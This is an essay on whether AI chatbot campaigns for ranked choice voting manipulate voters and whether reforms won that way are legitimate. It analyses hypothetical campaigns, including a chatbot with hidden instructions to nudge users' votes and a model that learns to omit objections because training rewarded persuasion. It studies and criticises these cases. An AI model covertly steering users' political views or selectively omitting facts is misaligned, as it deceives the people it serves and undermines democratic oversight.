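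The hidden-instruction campaign is manipulative on the first two definitions, because users don't know that their chatbot has a side and the company wants them to keep believing it is neutral. The campaign is less clearly manipulative on Klenk's definition, because a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to give only excellent arguments. That is a good reason not to rely on Klenk's definition alone. Hidden arguments hardly changed anyone's opinion in the trial by Velez and colleagues, but Noggle's definition covers attempts, and a company that tried and failed would still have wronged its users.

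The open campaign passes the first two tests easily. It passes Klenk's test only if its sponsor cares whether the arguments are good. An open campaign that chose every reply by its predicted effect would fail that test.

Whether the one-sided tailored campaign is manipulative depends on something different under each definition. Voters can see the arguments and may well realise a campaign is behind them, but they can't see what it has left out. Never having heard of exhausted ballots might be a vulnerability, but caring about small parties isn't. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the campaign is meant to make voters believe there are no serious objections, and on Klenk's, it depends on how the arguments are chosen.

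| Campaign | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Attempt to induce a faulty mental state (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | No, if the sponsor checks that the arguments are good |
| One-sided tailored | Partly: the arguments are visible, but the selection isn't | Yes, if it wants voters to think there are no serious objections | Yes, if it picks arguments only by their effect |
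| Fake-citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden-instruction | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The one-sided campaign also hides that an AI wrote its messages. This probably matters less than hiding the campaign's aim, since in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* disclosing the aim to persuade was the only disclosure that made a detectable difference.

Fishkin's definition of manipulation might settle the uncertain case. As Noggle quotes it, a message manipulates people if it aims to change their views in a way they wouldn't accept after thinking about it under good conditions. Fishkin's deliberative polls are designed to create those conditions, but ranked choice voting won a majority in the national poll and not in Pennsylvania's. If such polls decided what counts as manipulation, the same leaflet could be manipulative in one state but not in another, which would be strange.

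### Anna and Bob

Can someone manipulate by giving good reasons for a conclusion they sincerely believe? Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She avoids mentioning some facts about fetal development because they would probably make Bob wary of her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to react that way. Everything she does tell him is true and relevant.

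Breakey argues that Anna has "rationally manipulated" Bob. This happens when five conditions all hold.

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows a true fact or an argument that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the other person.
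5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the persuader to leave such things out.

Campaigners for ranked choice voting could easily end up in Anna's position. They know that exhausted ballots exist but seldom decide who wins. They may honestly believe that mentioning them would confuse voters more than inform them, and so leave them out.

Breakey thinks this is usually wrong because it disrespects Bob's autonomy. Bob presumably wanted to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, so he hasn't consented to Anna's filtering. Anna has also replaced his reasoning with hers. The method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it wouldn't work if Anna told Bob what she was doing. The resulting belief is also fragile, because a voter who first hears about exhausted ballots from an opponent's leaflet may drop the reform and stop trusting the people who recommended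 it.

Bob doesn't know that anything is missing, so his freedom to look things up is a weak defence for Anna. Breakey accepts that the importance of Bob believing the truth might justify her in a rare emergency, but warns that persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement. Anna may be wrong about the facts she left out, and by keeping them from Bob she loses a chance to find out.

### When true reasons mislead

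Mitchell and Douglas reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They define a clear case of rational persuasion as one in which somebody intentionally changes another person's attitude only by giving reasons, and the person changes it because of those reasons. Philosophers usually regard this as harmless. Mitchell and Douglas list five features that make influence wrong, at least when nothing more important outweighs them:

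- it interferes with someone's autonomy,
- it leads them into a mistake,
- it treats them as less than an equal,
- it harms them, or
- it comes from someone who has no standing to exert it.

They then argue that rational persuasion can have these features too.

Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills that is close to the one-sided tailored campaign. A politician talks about jobs in a conservative working-class district and doesn't mention supporting gay rights. Before a gay and lesbian group, the same politician talks about gay rights and leaves out a plan to cut AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas disagree, because the politician picks topics to win votes, and the group may care about the research as much as about their rights.

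A reform campaign can use this as a test. It can tell a supporter of a small party about spoilers because that voter cares about them most. But if the campaign learns that the voter also hates complicated procedures, and talks about spoilers to avoid discussing eight rounds of counting, it is doing what the politician did.

A persuader can also create a false belief with true statements. In another of their examples, Daphne knows the local shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it's open. She tells him, truthfully, that it is normally open at this hour and that the sign in the window says so. A reformer could do the same with New York's 2021 primary by saying that Eric Adams won with 50.4% of the final count. Many voters would conclude that most people who voted had backed him, when only about 43% had.

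Opponents of reform can use this method too, and they may only need to keep voters uncertain, because voters who are uncertain about a ballot measure tend to vote no. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment on climate change in which people read about a petition by 31,000 supposed scientists who doubted human-caused warming. When people also read that 97% of climate experts accept it, the two messages cancelled out, so even weak evidence was enough to keep people uncertain.

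Standing matters less here. Mitchell and Douglas are thinking of someone who gives an acquaintance unrequested advice about her pregnancy, whereas a public vote is everyone's business. A hidden-instruction campaign may be an exception, because people who ask a chatbot to plan their meals or help them through a divorce haven't invited its maker to bring up voting systems.

### A lawyer, a canvasser and a chatbot

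Lawyers routinely leave out inconvenient facts, and people don't usually accuse them of manipulating the jury just for that. Breakey's fifth condition explains why. Jurors know that a lawyer's job is to argue for one side, so they have a compelling reason to expect omissions. The law also regulates what lawyers may do, and the other side's lawyer addresses the same jury.

A canvasser with a campaign badge is in much the same position, at least as far as expectations go. Canvassers also have only a few minutes on the doorstep. Breakey accepts lack of time as a good excuse for leaving out a counterargument, provided the speaker uses the time for the points that seem most important.

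Both excuses are weaker for a chatbot. People know chatbots mainly as assistants that answer their questions, so they may expect balance even from one that works for a campaign. Breakey thinks manipulation remains possible when expectations are unclear, as they are with newspaper columnists or a friend who sells cars. A chatbot can also talk for as long as the voter likes, so lack of time wouldn't explain why it made 25 factual claims about ranked choice voting without mentioning exhausted ballots.

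A leaflet for the general public can't address every reader's concerns, as Breakey concedes. But a chatbot that has asked voters what worries them can identify which facts they would want to hear, so steering away from those facts is deliberate. An honest chatbot can use the same information to answer a voter's specific doubt. Since tailoring adds so little persuasive force, a campaign would lose little by being honest.

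It isn't always clear who chose the omission. If the sponsor tells the model to avoid mentioning exhausted ballots, the sponsor did. But a model might learn to avoid mentioning them because its training rewarded persuasion, without anyone having thought about it. Noggle raises a similar puzzle about campaign advertisements. If manipulation means offering reasons that one knows to be bad, whose opinion of the reasons counts when dozens of people may have written the advertisement? Breakey's definition might not cover the trained model, because no one deliberately suppressed anything. Klenk's would, because somebody trained it to persuade without checking how it did so.

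Holding a million one-sided conversations at once doesn't make any of them manipulative. But Mitchell and Douglas claim that the reach, speed and precision of online communication can make wrongful persuasion more frequent or more serious, and let it affect more people. Scale also removes a safeguard that exists in court, where the opposing lawyer hears every word. The political scientist William Gorton, whom Noggle quotes, observes that reporters and fact-checkers lack the resources to monitor every targeted message. Private conversations are even harder to monitor. A campaign could restore some of this safeguard by publishing its arguments and, if users agreed, a sample of its transcripts.

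Voters might also end up badly informed without anyone manipulating them. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (Marin, 2024) replies to Mitchell and Douglas that the online environment is to blame. People who look for a healthier diet online find plausible reasons for opposite conclusions. If they can't judge which reasons are stronger, they may side with whoever reached them first. Two honest chatbots arguing about vote transfers could leave voters in the same position.

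Persistence can be manipulative even when a campaign hides nothing. Some philosophers define one kind of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a child's nagging. A reform campaign that sent every voter 40 texts would be nagging, even if it clearly labelled each one. Noggle has more recently tried to bring pressure and trickery under one definition, on the grounds that both lead people into some kind of mistake. People who give in to nagging are mistaken in that they act against their own better judgement.

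### Judging the output instead of the intention

AI developers need a definition of manipulation they can apply to a model's replies without deciding whether the model intends anything. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, distinguishes two kinds of output that are likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to make their own decisions.

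They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite sound evidence about the benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body.

Fact-heavy chatbots are a harder example, because it is still unclear why more claims persuade people better. People may weigh each claim, which would make this rational persuasion. But they may instead take a long list as a sign that the argument must be strong, and a chatbot that relies on this mental shortcut may be manipulating them, even if it uses the same words. We therefore can't tell from the experiments which kind of persuasion they measured.

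El-Sayed and colleagues also map the psychological mechanisms through which models persuade, and the model features that make each mechanism possible. Broadly, these mechanisms can work by escaping people's notice or by stirring up feelings that overpower their considered judgement. By studying them, developers can look for manipulation in how a model persuades, before it has harmed anyone. For example, they could train a second model to flag manipulative replies.

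They argue that three things make conversations with AI riskier than older forms of persuasion. A model can adjust its tactics to each reply, it can shift someone's opinion over a long period in steps too small to notice, and humans review very few of the conversations. A reform campaign can't do much about the adjusting of tactics without giving up conversation altogether. It can avoid shifting opinions gradually by keeping its contacts with each voter short. How many conversations humans review depends partly on the campaign's budget.

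### Could manipulation be good?

Some philosophers think democracies need a certain amount of manipulation. Fischer and Illies (2024), in *A Plea for a "Good" Manipulation in Democratic Mass Societies*, argue that people are only sometimes rational, and that argument often fails because people lack the time, ability or willingness to listen. They define manipulation as influencing people through their feelings, by making an option seem pleasant or unpleasant. They hold that such influence leaves people free to refuse and is neither good nor bad in itself.

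Their examples are fairly persuasive. Cigarette packets in Germany carry horrible pictures of diseased organs, which are supposed to frighten and disgust smokers. During the Covid pandemic, New Zealand's "Be Kind" campaign used songs and heart-warming stories to get people to look after one another. Neither campaign hid its purpose. Fischer and Illies would accept manipulation only if it

- serves a public interest and goals that people generally recognise as good,
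- goes no further than necessary,
- is lawful and respects citizens' rights,
- is transparent and involves no deception, and
- doesn't undermine social peace or the environment in the long run.

An emotional appeal should also invite people to think about what they are doing. This is meant to answer the objection that working on people's feelings insults their dignity as rational beings. A smoker who recoils from the picture on a cigarette pack can still read the warning beside it and decide that the warning is right.

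Part of the disagreement is about what "manipulation" means. Fischer and Illies count Churchill's wartime speeches as manipulation, whereas Noggle finds it implausible that stirring emotions made them manipulative. On Noggle's account, fear is a problem only if it is out of proportion to the danger. Much of what Fischer and Illies defend is therefore not what the other philosophers mean by manipulation.

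Their conditions also rule out most of what a reform campaign might want to do, because people disagree about whether its goals are good. Nearly everyone agrees that lung disease is bad, but not that ranked choice voting is good. The public decides that by voting, so campaigners who justify manipulating voters by saying the reform is good are assuming the answer to the question on the ballot. Their opponents could justify manipulating voters against it in the same way. Fischer and Illies are mainly writing about governments, but a government would be no better placed to judge, since its members won office under the existing rules. Encouraging people to vote would be a more suitable goal.

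The other objection is that these campaigns would work less well if they disclosed their methods. The picture on a cigarette packet still works when smokers know exactly what it is for. The organizers of a fake-citizen campaign could hardly admit in each post that they had invented its author to make the reform look popular. Fischer and Illies would reject that campaign anyway, because it is deceptive. The one-sided tailored campaign is less obviously deceptive, but it would also be less persuasive if its organizers admitted leaving out facts that they thought might put the reader off.

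Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, so reformers might still argue that a little of it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But changing a voting system is less urgent, because reformers who lose honestly can usually try again at a later election.

### Conditions for an open campaign

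Taken together, these arguments suggest what an open campaign would have to do to avoid manipulating voters.

1. The chatbot tells people at the start that it is an AI, who is paying for it, and that it wants them to vote yes.
2. It makes only true claims, and doesn't arrange them to create a false impression.
3. The sponsor believes the arguments are good, and doesn't select them by their effect alone.
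4. The chatbot answers objections fully, and raises the most serious ones itself if the conversation goes on long enough.
5. It doesn't fake emotions, exploit people's insecurities, or keep contacting people who don't reply.
6. The sponsor publishes the chatbot's instructions and main arguments so that outsiders can check them.

Under the first condition, voters can see the influence and know to expect an advocate. This probably makes the chatbot less persuasive, but only by removing influence that depended on people not knowing its purpose. The second condition comes from Noggle's definition and is the least controversial, though every chatbot built so far makes some mistakes.

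Philosophers would argue more about the third. Campaigns have always tested which messages work, and a sound argument is arguably still sound if a cynic chose it. El-Sayed and colleagues leave motives out of their definitions. By contrast, the political theorist Keith Dowding, as Noggle explains, requires honest persuaders to offer the reasons that convinced them and to be willing to change their own minds. No campaign chatbot could meet the second requirement, because its sponsor settled the conclusion before the conversation began. But failing to meet Dowding's ideal doesn't prove that a campaign is manipulative. Nathaniel Klemp, another political theorist, describes a middle ground of "strategic persuasion", which is legitimate but less desirable than deliberation.

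The fourth condition is the most disputed. By Breakey's definition, an advocate that doesn't mention exhausted ballots is not rationally manipulating voters, as long as they know it is an advocate. Mitchell and Douglas would be stricter, since a one-sided selection of information can still mislead people who know where it came from. The stricter view seems safer for a chatbot, because a voter who reads the notice at the start may stop thinking of the chatbot as a campaigner after ten patient and helpful answers.

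Under the fifth condition, Dowding allows an emotional appeal if the persuader genuinely feels the emotion, and for the same reasons that are supposed to move the listener. A canvasser who is angry about a spoiled election can therefore say so. It is doubtful that a chatbot can feel anger, so it would do better to quote the canvasser than to express anger as its own.

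## Would a reform won this way be legitimate in principle?

An open campaign could win a reform legitimately if its opponents also had a fair chance to be heard. A campaign that used fake citizens or hidden instructions could not, even if officials counted every vote correctly. Whether the one-sided tailored campaign could do so is harder to judge and depends on what makes a vote legitimate.

A decision is legitimate here if the way it was made gives citizens good reason to accept it, even those on the losing side. This is separate from whether the reform is a good idea, so a group can impose a good voting system illegitimately.

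### Three grounds of legitimacy

The simplest reason to consider such a reform legitimate is that it won a fair vote, in which everyone could take part and every vote counted equally. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, discusses a well-known argument for deciding this way, based on proofs published by Rae and by Taylor in 1969. Under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Suppose three people vote on a change, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose it, whatever the others think. Under majority rule, you lose only when both of the others disagree with you, so you get your way 75% of the time. If the change needed all three votes, you would always get your way when you opposed it but only 25% of the time when you favoured it, or 62.5% overall.

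The proof takes people's opinions as given. A second ground of legitimacy is that people formed those opinions freely. Lafont, a political philosopher, points out that a majority imposes its laws on people who have an equal right to make them. It therefore owes the minority reasons that address their actual concerns, so that they could come to obey the law "of their own accord". In Lafont's example, a mother who wants her son to stop texting while driving owes him a proper answer even if she finds his arguments silly. If they were arguing about his vegan diet, she might find his arguments just as silly at first and end up convinced, which is a risk people with power have to take when they deliberate.

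The third ground is an equal opportunity to influence the decision. The philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes formal influence, such as the right to vote, from informal influence, which comes from resources such as money and free time that people can use to change other people's votes. He considers unequal informal influence as much a threat to equality as unequal votes, because "influence is influence". *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) builds on this view and counts the ability to get an audience as another source of informal influence. By Brown's standard, two people who are equally keen to spread their political views, and equally good at it, should have the same chance of being heard.

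A campaign can satisfy one of these grounds and fail another. If a billionaire pays for an open campaign and the other side can't afford to reply, the count is fair and the arguments are honest, but the two sides don't have an equal chance to influence the result. If two equally rich groups both invent thousands of citizens, they are evenly matched, but they mislead voters about what other people think. In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, voters had months to consider the assembly's proposal, but it failed with 57.7% support because the rules gave extra weight to votes against it.

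No real campaign fully meets the third standard. In 2024, American reformers raised far more money than their opponents and spent most of it on ordinary advertising. Condemning an AI campaign for an inequality that people accept in every other campaign would be unfair, so the useful question is whether AI makes that inequality worse.

### A few suppliers of arguments

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper, thinks it could. The argument has four steps.

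1. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all alone.
2. People therefore depend on a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by the media, think tanks, universities and one another. It works well when it offers a fair sample of the arguments.
3. AI can produce arguments in enormous numbers within minutes.
4. Only a handful of companies can build and run the leading models.

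A few companies could decide which arguments the public hears. McKenna thinks this would be worrying even if the companies meant well and promoted only conclusions they believed. The argument doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than people, since it is about the quantity of arguments and who controls them.

The usual reply is that AI helps poor groups more than rich ones, because it gives them cheaply what rich groups already had. This answers the fourth step well, since almost anyone can use a leading model even though few organisations can build one. A group that trains a small downloadable model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, doesn't need any company's permission.

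But AI does much less to help a poor group find an audience. Brown cites an analysis of Twitter in which the top 1% of users received far more attention than the other 99% combined. Wealthy speakers can also buy advertisements or pay a platform to promote their posts. Cheap AI could even make money more important, because if every group can write well, the groups that can afford an audience have the advantage.

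Equal access does not guarantee a better debate either. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which political elites pay to shift public opinion. In the model, elites polarize the public faster as persuasion gets cheaper. Competition between them can reduce or increase polarization, depending on factors such as the cost of persuasion and how long each side keeps power.

McKenna's argument is more convincing about AI companies than about reform groups. A company that rents its model to both sides of a referendum could refuse to serve one side, or could give it weaker arguments, which that side might never discover. The hidden-instruction campaign is the clearest case, because the company itself takes a side.

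Brown's remedy is for social media platforms to guarantee every verified account a minimum audience for a limited number of political posts each week. A citizen with doubts about vote transfers would then reach some readers, and nobody would have to silence the reformers. However, this would not address private conversations with chatbots.

### Millions of private conversations

Altman's complaint that AI replaces a common debate with private ones depends on three claims: that citizens should decide by hearing and answering one another, that a chatbot argues with each voter alone, and that these conversations replace public debate instead of adding to it.

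Lafont's account supports the first claim. If an objection matters to some citizens, the majority has to answer it in public deliberation. A chatbot may give a voter an excellent answer about exhausted ballots, but opponents of the reform never hear it, so they can't challenge it.

The second claim is true, but it is also true of canvassing. Few people would call a referendum illegitimate because canvassers tailored their pitch to each voter on the doorstep, as Working America's did. If private, tailored conversation is acceptable from a person, Altman needs to explain what changes when a machine does it.

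One difference between canvassers and chatbots is that canvassers are citizens too, and a campaign has to persuade each of them to volunteer. They discuss the script with one another, and any of them can object to a misleading line, refuse to use it or show it to a reporter. A chatbot campaign can hold a million conversations using one set of instructions without any volunteer agreeing to them. Publishing the instructions would restore only some of this check, because readers can object to them but can't quit the campaign as volunteers can.

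The third claim has the least support. If only about 1% of voters talk to the chatbot, as the results of campaign texting suggest, nearly everyone else will still hear about the reform from the news, official pamphlets and people they know. Even a voter who spends 14 minutes with a chatbot can read a newspaper afterwards. Altman would have a stronger case against a campaign that argued only in private and refused to debate in public, but an open campaign can send someone to debate its opponents on television.

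### Who answers for the words?

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* asks "Whom do you hold accountable?" when an important campaign argument comes from an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch similarly suggest that people expect political persuasion to be authentic and accountable, and that handing it to a machine upsets these expectations.

McKenna suggests that AI persuasion might lack the "skin in the game" that human persuaders have. Human persuaders either believe what they say or have to look as if they do, so they have something to lose if it turns out to be false. A language model will write an argument that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, one that it is fine. McKenna compares it to the sophists of ancient Greece, who by reputation would argue any side for a fee. A single model could likewise write the entire campaigns for and against ranked choice voting.

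Having nothing at stake doesn't necessarily make a model's words worse. As McKenna concedes, people with something at stake also have a reason to lie. And a group that puts its name on a chatbot does have its reputation at stake, just as the public holds politicians responsible for every line of a speech, even if somebody else wrote it.

The value of naming a sponsor depends on what happens to sponsors that mislead people. A candidate caught lying may lose the next election, but a committee formed to pass one ballot measure may close the day after the vote. Ordinary ballot campaigns already have this weakness, so naming the sponsor only brings an AI campaign up to a fairly low standard. The sponsor could do better by keeping transcripts and publicly correcting false claims before the vote, when a correction can still change the result.

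The law itself raises a similar problem if an AI wrote the first draft. Altman asks how anyone can then debate the intent behind the proposal. A ranked choice law, for instance, needs a rule for when two candidates tie for last place, and a court may later want to know what an unclear clause was for. Before submitting a draft, the sponsor should be able to explain every clause in its own words.

In a fake-citizen campaign, the apparent speakers don't exist, so nobody vouches for what they say. Altman wants strict financial and legal penalties for anyone who funds or deploys fake-citizen accounts, and independent auditors with the power to inspect the AI systems campaigns use. He admits that legislation is slow. Chile passed a cybercrime law in 1993 but did not add offences such as phishing until 2022.

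### Small effects and large power

The objections so far are about what a campaign says or who says it. Some political philosophers think the main problem with automated influence is instead the power it gives to whoever controls it. They have mostly written about online advertising and recommendation systems, but their argument fits the hidden-instruction campaign well.

1. The instruction makes each user about one percentage point more likely to vote yes.
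2. A million voters use the chatbot, so the company gains about 10,000 votes.
3. Nobody authorised the company to have this influence, and outsiders can't easily measure it or stop it.
4. Power over the rules of government should answer to the people who live under them.

Therefore the company's influence is illegitimate, even if no single user has suffered much. Users' agreement to the chatbot's terms of service doesn't make it legitimate, because the new voting system will also govern neighbours who never used the chatbot, and users can't consent for them.

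Every successful campaign adds up small effects, so the first two steps can't be enough to condemn one. Defend Oregon's guides probably decided two measures, though they had only a slight effect on each household. The cases differ in the third step. The guides arrived in letterboxes under the group's name, and opponents could read them and send their own. An open campaign that publishes its arguments is in much the same position. Opponents can't reply to a secret instruction because they don't know it exists.

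The argument also applies to a company that never gives such an instruction. If the company could swing a close referendum without anyone noticing, citizens depend on its restraint. That is a reason for outside checks on popular chatbots, whether or not anyone is using them to campaign. It is less clear who should do the checking, but an independent body like an electoral commission would be a better choice than elected officials, who have an interest in whether any reform passes.

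### Should changing the rules be harder?

A campaign for a new tax could be unequal, private and hard to hold to account in the same ways. There are two main reasons to set a higher standard for a campaign for a new voting system.

The winners of a vote on the rules may keep their advantage after the public has changed its mind. Altman gives the example of Qatar, where 90.6% of voters in November 2024 approved a change that abolished elections to the Shura Council, the country's legislature. Regardless of how the vote was conducted, the change removed one way Qataris might have reversed it.

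People are also strongly tempted to choose rules that suit themselves. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) explains that this stops them from tailoring the rules to their own advantage. Real voters, however, know which party they support and can often guess which voting system would help it.

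But a higher standard for change protects the existing rules, which may never have met that standard. New Zealand used plurality voting for more than a century before holding a national referendum on replacing it. Parties that did well under the old rules also tailor the rules to their own advantage when they defend them. Republican legislatures in 19 states have banned ranked choice voting by ordinary majorities. It would be odd to hold reformers to a stricter test than the people blocking them.

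It seems fairer to base the standard on how hard a change is to reverse. Voters can still repeal ranked choice voting after adopting it, and Alaskans have voted twice on whether to do so. A campaign for it should meet a somewhat higher standard than a campaign for a tax, but a much lower one than a campaign to abolish elections.

### Assemblies can bypass citizens too

Landemore and Fishkin would avoid many of these problems by having randomly chosen citizens deliberate. Their approach has to pass the same tests, though, and Lafont thinks one version fails.

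Lafont objects to "blind deference", which means deferring to others when you have no reason to expect them to decide as you would if you had thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. Lafont argues that citizens also defer blindly when they must accept whatever a random sample of the public decides. The members of a citizens' assembly may be well informed and fair-minded, but for all you know their values differ from yours and their decision could go either way. Deferring to the majority of the whole public is just as blind.

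Even if people freely agreed to defer, they would not be governing themselves. Lafont compares them to citizens who freely choose a dictator to make every decision but keep the right to withdraw their consent later.

Some voters in British Columbia supported the single transferable vote because they trusted the assembly, though they knew little about the system. Lafont accepts such shortcuts if voters have reason to believe that the people they follow share their interests and values. It is debatable whether these voters had such a reason. They saw the assembly's members as ordinary people like themselves, but ordinary people disagree about politics. They would have had a much better reason to trust the assembly if they had read its members' reasoning and found that those members cared about the same things they did.

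*Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, an essay on Lafont's work, says that giving assemblies the power to decide bypasses "the actual broader public". An AI campaign at least tries to persuade that public. Lafont does not object to assemblies that contribute to public debate, and prefers them to assemblies that make the decisions. She would therefore accept an assembly that studied ranked choice voting, published its reasons and left the decision to a referendum, but not one that adopted the system itself.

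By Lafont's test, voters who just ask a campaign's chatbot how to vote and follow its recommendation are deferring blindly, because it will recommend a yes to everyone, whatever their values. They aren't deferring to anyone if they consider the chatbot's arguments and find them convincing. An open campaign should therefore have its chatbot decline to give voting advice and offer the campaign's reasons instead.

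### A measure that passes by 51 to 49

Suppose the proposal passes in the imaginary state with 51% of the vote, and the AI campaign added three points. Of the 2 million voters, 1,020,000 voted yes and 980,000 voted no. Without the 60,000 voters the campaign persuaded, the yes vote would have been 960,000, and the proposal would have lost.

That alone can't make the result illegitimate. Something decides every close vote, and without the chatbot it might have been a television debate or the weather. How the campaign won over the 60,000 matters more, and two tests can help judge that.

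*Would the voters still endorse their votes if they learned how the campaign had persuaded them?* If 20,000 of the converts, a third of them, would take their votes back, the result becomes a tie and the reform loses its majority. After an open campaign they should have little to regret, because they knew from the start who was talking to them and why. After a fake-citizen campaign, one in three could easily feel cheated. Some no voters may feel cheated by the opposing campaign, so a fair test has to include them too.

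The test has a weakness, because people also change their minds for other reasons. If only a third of the campaign's effect remained a month later, support would fall from 51% to 49% even if nobody learned how it was won. In a survey, many converts would no longer back the reform, but most of them would have drifted back to their old opinion rather than rejected the method. Some people will also defend their vote simply because it was theirs. A better version of the test is whether learning the method would give voters a good reason to reconsider.

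One test of legitimacy is whether the reform's supporters would accept the same campaign from their opponents. Suppose a proposal for ranked choice voting would have won with 51%, but an AI campaign against it cut that to 48%. Supporters would have little reason to complain about a labelled chatbot that described exhausted ballots accurately. They would be furious to discover that the campaign had invented thousands of worried neighbours on social media, or that a popular chatbot had secret instructions to raise doubts about the system. They would probably grumble about true but one-sided leaflets and accept them as ordinary politics, though perhaps less readily if the leaflets were tailored to each voter's fears.

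This test has to swap resources as well as methods. A rich group may accept a rule that lets both sides spend without limit because it expects to win under that rule, so it should imagine that its opponents have the money. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also acknowledges an old criticism of such symmetry, that treating unequal groups the same way can preserve the inequality. Reformers who face a hostile legislature might say that they need methods their opponents don't. That could justify giving them more help to be heard, but not inventing supporters, since deception wrongs voters as well as opponents.

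A campaign can pass one test and fail the other. A voter who first noticed the reform because of a fake neighbour might then read about it carefully and stand by a yes vote. With that voter, the campaign passes the first test but fails the second. A legitimate campaign should pass both, and of the four, only the open campaign clearly does. The one-sided tailored campaign may pass both if opponents could find out what messages it was sending and had a real chance to reply.

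In practice nobody would know that the campaign had added three points. Oregon's campaign left out some voters at random so that researchers could measure its effect, but campaigns rarely do this. The legitimacy of a close result therefore has to depend on things people can check, such as who paid, what the chatbot told voters and whether the other side could answer, rather than on whether the campaign was decisive.

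### Waiting periods and supermajorities

Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote, with time set aside for structured public debate. He cites Qatar as an example to avoid, because it held its referendum only a few weeks after announcing it. He also criticises Hungary's government for organising its 2025 consultation on Ukraine's membership of the European Union in a matter of weeks.

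A waiting period would give opponents time to organise and reporters time to examine a chatbot's claims. It would do less to limit AI persuasion than one might hope. The effects fade with time, but a campaign could still save its conversations for the last few days before the vote.

A supermajority rule would stop a measure that passed by 51 to 49. If the law required 60%, a campaign that added three points could no longer carry a proposal from 48% to victory. But it could carry one from 58%, so a small campaign could still decide the result when support was close to the new threshold. The rule also weakens the first ground of legitimacy, because it takes three yes votes to balance two no votes, which favors people who like the existing system. A determined minority could block a popular reform by using a chatbot to hold support at 59%.

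### A second vote

A third remedy is to ask voters again. New Zealand has done this more thoroughly than most countries. In 1978 and 1981, the Labour Party won more votes than the governing National Party but fewer seats, according to the ACE Project, an online library on elections. Social Credit, a smaller party, won more than 20% of the vote in 1981 but only two of more than 90 seats. Labour took office in 1984 and set up a Royal Commission, which recommended a mixed-member proportional system like the one Ontario later rejected. According to the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, the Royal Commission wanted the change only if the public understood and supported it.

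Three referendums followed.

| Year | Question | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Keep plurality voting or change it? | Advisory | 84.7% for change |
| 1993 | Plurality voting or the mixed-member system? | Binding | 53.9% for the mixed-member system |
| 2011 | Keep the mixed-member system? | Advisory | 57.8% to keep it |

In 1992 voters also chose among four possible replacements, and 70.5% picked the mixed-member system. If the government had acted on that result alone, the reform would have seemed overwhelmingly popular, though only 55% of registered electors had voted. By 1993 both sides had well-organised lobby groups, and NZHistory describes "a barrage of television and newspaper advertisements". The 1993 vote was held alongside a general election, which raised turnout to 85%, and the majority was much smaller. The questions were different, so the fall doesn't measure how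 many people changed their minds, but it does show that an early, lopsided vote can be a poor guide to what people will choose once the alternative is definite and its opponents have organised.

The government also paid for neutral information before both votes. The ACE Project reports that the government appointed an independent panel, headed by the country's Chief Ombudsman and with a substantial budget, to explain the options. The panel told voters that coalition governments would be more likely under the new system. After the first election under it, in October 1996, the parties took two months to form a coalition, but voters had known about this drawback when they chose the system. Having such a panel write the facts its chatbot uses would be about the best approach an AI campaign could take.

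The 2011 vote came 15 years after that first election. Peden's *Declaration of Result of the Referendum on New Zealand's Voting System* gives the totals as 1,267,955 to keep the system and 926,819 to change it. By then voters had lived through five elections under the system and could judge it from experience, which is a large advantage over relying on arguments. It is harder for an advocate to mislead people about how a system has worked than about how it will work. New Zealand did better here than Nevada, whose second vote on ranked choice voting came before anyone there had used it.

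In these votes, no system won 60% in a straight choice. A 60% rule would have blocked the change in 1993 and, if it had also applied to keeping the new system, ended that system in 2011.

Once a reform is in place, any preference for the status quo favours it, so a later vote isn't a neutral test. A reform can also create its own supporters. The Royal Commission had argued that the mixed-member system would represent Māori better, and in 2011 between 79% and 86% of voters in each of the seven Māori electorates wanted to keep it, compared with 45% in Clutha-Southland, a rural electorate in the far south. Someone who dislikes the system could call this entrenchment, but we would also expect this result if the reform had worked as promised.

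For the measure that passed by 51 to 49, a second vote after two or three elections would still be a good safeguard. A campaign that won by deception would have to deceive voters again years later, after they had used the system and opponents had had time to investigate. The original measure would have to set the date, because legislators elected under the new system might otherwise cancel the vote. New Zealand's 2011 vote was only advisory, according to Te Ara's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*, and a binding vote would give the losing side a firmer guarantee. Reformers who are confident in their system should be willing to offer one, since they would surely want the same if their opponents had won by two points.

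## Would citizens accept the result?

No published study seems to have measured whether people accept a political reform that AI helped to win. Experiments on related questions suggest that many voters would dislike even a campaign that disclosed its use of AI, though they could still accept the result. Fake citizens are probably the greatest threat to acceptance, because people who discover them have reason to doubt the real supporters too.

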